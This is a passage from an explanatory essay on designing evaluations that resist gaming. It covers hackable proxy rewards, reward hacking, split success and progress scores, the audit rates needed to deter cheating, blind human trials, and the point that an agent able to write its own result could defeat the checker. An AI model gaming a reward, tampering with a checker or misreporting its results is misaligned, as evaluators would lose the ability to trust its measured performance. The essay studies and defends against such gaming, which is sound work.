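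The result changes for a finite list of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes some policies without copying the true ranking. It may be hard to find because the designer would need to know something about the true ranking, which the evaluation is supposed to discover. Still, ten finished robots form only 45 pairs for a metric to rank correctly. If a team trains against the same metric, training can reach far more policies, including ones that the metric ranks wrongly.

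Limiting the optimisation also helps, because a shorter search may end before it finds the metric's flaws. For example, designers can stop training when a separate check shows that true performance has begun to fall, though further training might have brought some real improvement.

This definition of hackability may be too strict to predict what happens in practice. One badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no search would find it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, four of nine flawed rewards caused no fall in the true objective as the networks grew.

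*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of some base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition, under which the proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Evaluators can roughly test for this by having people compare the top-scoring entry with an older system.

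### One number or several

Any single metric can mislead, so designers may prefer to publish several. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often robots finished a task and what share of its conditions they met. On a humanoid robot, none of the five policies finished any task, but the average share of conditions each met ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 percent, a difference the success rate alone would not have shown.

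Progress scores can also make a policy look better than it is. One policy got a laptop almost closed in 24 of 25 attempts but finished closing it in only seven. On one type of robot arm, LingBot-VLA v2 scored higher than GR00T N1.7 on progress (59.4 to 56.4 percent) but lower on success (40.8 to 42.4 percent). Both gaps could be due to chance, but each team could advertise the metric that put its policy ahead.

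In the BASALT contest, teams built programs for four tasks in the video game Minecraft. The organisers rated every entry separately on each task, then had to combine the results to choose one winner. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they divided each task's ratings by their spread so that no task would dominate. But if all the entries performed alike on some task, the spread would be tiny, and dividing by it would make trivial differences large. They therefore never divided by less than 1.

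Even so, the winning team, KAIROS, owed its average of 0.67 to a rating of 2.81 for building a waterfall. On the other three tasks alone, it would have come fourth. Readers can work this out because the organisers published the rating for each task, which is good practice even when a contest needs an overall winner.

### Secret or reproducible tests

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended that people write more benchmark tasks privately, so that models can't learn the answers in training. This takes more work, and secrecy hides mistakes. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tasks because it could read their tests and reference solutions. If a company reports its own score on its own secret test, outsiders can check neither the score nor the test. It would help if an independent group held the test and published it once it was retired, but a fault might still go unnoticed for years.

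Another approach is to use a new task every time. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 comparisons between systems, each on a different task, at 124 sites that included homes, parks and factories. This left no fixed test to memorise, but it also means other researchers can't repeat the test exactly. To check whether the rankings were consistent, the team repeatedly split the sites into two groups and ranked the systems separately in each. For two types of robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85 percent of pairs of systems. For the third type, they agreed on only 59 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

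### Fixed rules or human judgement

The BASALT organisers chose tasks that are hard to define in code, such as building a house that suits a village. Human judges watched videos of two programs attempting the same task and picked the better one. In 2021, Shah and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking.

About 80 percent of those judgements were draws. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share fell to between 27 and 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task. That year the organisers recruited judges online, asked them to explain each choice and discarded poor answers. The change of judges alone may explain the fall, but the explanations made careless answers easier to detect.

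Human judges can still reward work that misses the purpose of a contest. In one contest, the organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, but the 2022 winner relied partly on hand-written scripts. The organisers allowed any method and gave separate prizes for interesting research. Banning such scripts would have required them to check every entry and keep clarifying the rule. One of the research prizes went to a team that had scored slightly below the organisers' own baseline program.

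In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two robot policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score and said which they preferred. Running all seven policies on every task produced a reference ranking, and rankings based on 612 of the paired comparisons matched it more closely than a conventional fixed test did. This result somewhat favours the new method, because the reference ranking used the same tasks that the evaluators had chosen.

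Evaluators often gave two policies equal progress scores but still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently. These preferences may reflect what users want, or they may reward style. Atreya and colleagues did not test how dishonest evaluators would affect the results. They also note that letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it hard to measure the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle.

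A more controlled method is the blind trial. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes one. The researchers ran every policy from the same starting arrangement in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching. Before each attempt, an evaluator arranged the objects on the table to match a picture overlaid on the live camera image. The evaluators then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

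Other people rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed about success in only 2.31 percent of them. The best vision-language model in FailBench was wrong about ten times as often. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because two people can make the same mistake and the tasks differ. Blinding the judges also helps keep their errors equal across policies, so those errors are less likely to reverse a ranking. It wouldn't help against a policy that makes a robot hand only appear to grasp an object, because that would also fool a judge who didn't know which policy was running.

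The main drawback is the amount of testing required. The Toyota researchers ran 50 attempts for each policy on each task under each condition. For a policy that succeeds half the time, that still leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Nguyen and colleagues employed up to 30 full-time operators. Rankings based on random samples of about 1,100 of their comparisons agreed with the final ranking on 90 percent of pairs on average, but 95 percent agreement took almost 4,800 comparisons. Choosing the most informative pairs of systems to compare reduced the number needed for about 90 percent agreement to 400 to 500. These percentages measure agreement with the final ranking, which may itself be wrong.

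### Repairing a metric or keeping its history

Scores from a repaired metric may no longer be comparable with older results, as CARLA's organisers warned when they changed their driving score. Switching to a different benchmark disrupts comparisons more. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's second audit gives CAIS a reason to switch benchmarks again.

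Designers can keep some past results comparable by scoring a few systems with both versions of the metric. Suppose an old model scored 60 on the first version and a new one scores 58 on the second. These scores can't be compared directly because they come from different versions. If the old model scores 50 on the second version, the new model is eight points better on that version.

Designers who keep full recordings can rescore old attempts without rerunning them. This works when the only error was in how the attempts were judged, but it can be unfair to entrants who adapted to the old rule. For example, a car that parked early to protect its CARLA score might have driven on under a different formula. Designers should therefore give a repaired metric a new version number and keep the old results available under the old number.

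### When spot checks deter gaming

Organisers who can't remove a loophole can audit some of the entries. Suppose an honest entry would score 60 and gaming would add 20 points. If audits always detect gaming and a caught entry scores zero, auditing a fraction *q* of entries gives a gamed entry an average score of 80(1 − *q*). This is no better than 60 once *q* reaches 1/4, so the organisers must audit at least a quarter of entries. For an honest score *h* and a gain *g*, the required fraction is

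*q* = *g* / (*h* + *g*).

Real audits will miss some gaming. If they detect half the gaming in the entries they cover, the organisers have to audit half of all entries. If they detect less than a quarter, even auditing every entry won't be enough.

The penalty matters just as much. If the organisers only take away the 20 extra points, a caught entry still scores 60, so a team loses nothing by trying. If they give a caught entry zero and also ban the team from the next contest, where it would have scored another 60, they need to audit only one entry in seven. But harsh penalties can hurt honest teams when auditors make mistakes. Suppose a caught entry scores zero with no ban, and audits catch 90 percent of the gamed entries they examine but wrongly condemn 10 percent of the honest ones. The organisers would then need to audit about 30 percent of entries, and about 3 percent of all honest entries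 would score zero.

A weak team has less to lose, so deterring it takes more audits. If its honest score is 10 and gaming would add 20, the organisers have to audit two-thirds of entries to deter it. If only first place wins anything, auditing less than 100 percent of entries may not deter a team with no honest chance of winning.

Organisers can deal with this by auditing every potential winner. In the 2021 BASALT contest, Shah and colleagues read the training code of the leading entries and retrained them, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. They checked that the retrained versions behaved like the submitted ones. They didn't have to disqualify anyone, perhaps because the checks deterred cheating or because nobody had planned to cheat.

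All of this assumes that someone chooses whether to game the score. Audits can't deter a team that doesn't know its robot benefits from a loophole. Audits affect a learning algorithm only if the results change its reward, as with the block-recycling robot, where the judge had to catch four runs in five.

### An order of repair

It makes sense to start with repairs that cost honest entrants little, and to restrict what they may do only if gaming continues.

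| Step | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct instructions that disagree with the checker | Systems have to run those tasks again |
| 2 | Fix the checker, test it on known successes and failures, and rescore saved attempts | Review time and a new version number |
| 3 | Publish success, progress and penalties separately | Teams can advertise whichever number suits them |
| 4 | Replace broken test cases or change the scoring formula | New results are harder to compare with old ones |
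| 5 | Audit every entry in line for a prize | Staff time and the risk of false accusations |
| 6 | Use hidden or constantly changing tests | Outsiders can't easily repeat the results |
| 7 | Have people judge the leading entries in blind trials | Many paid hours and fewer attempts |
| 8 | Limit submissions, training data or methods | Some honest approaches become impossible |

Isolating the scorer from software agents should come before any of these steps, because an agent that can write its own result can defeat most of the other fixes.

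Designers can use the error rates to decide whether each repair was worthwhile. Suppose a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a stricter checker lowers *a* by five percentage points but raises *b* by two. The measured success rate loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 point of false successes and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points of real ones, so it becomes less accurate if it was already close to the truth. The stricter checker may still be better if the metric will also serve as a training reward, because training could make the accepted failures much more common.
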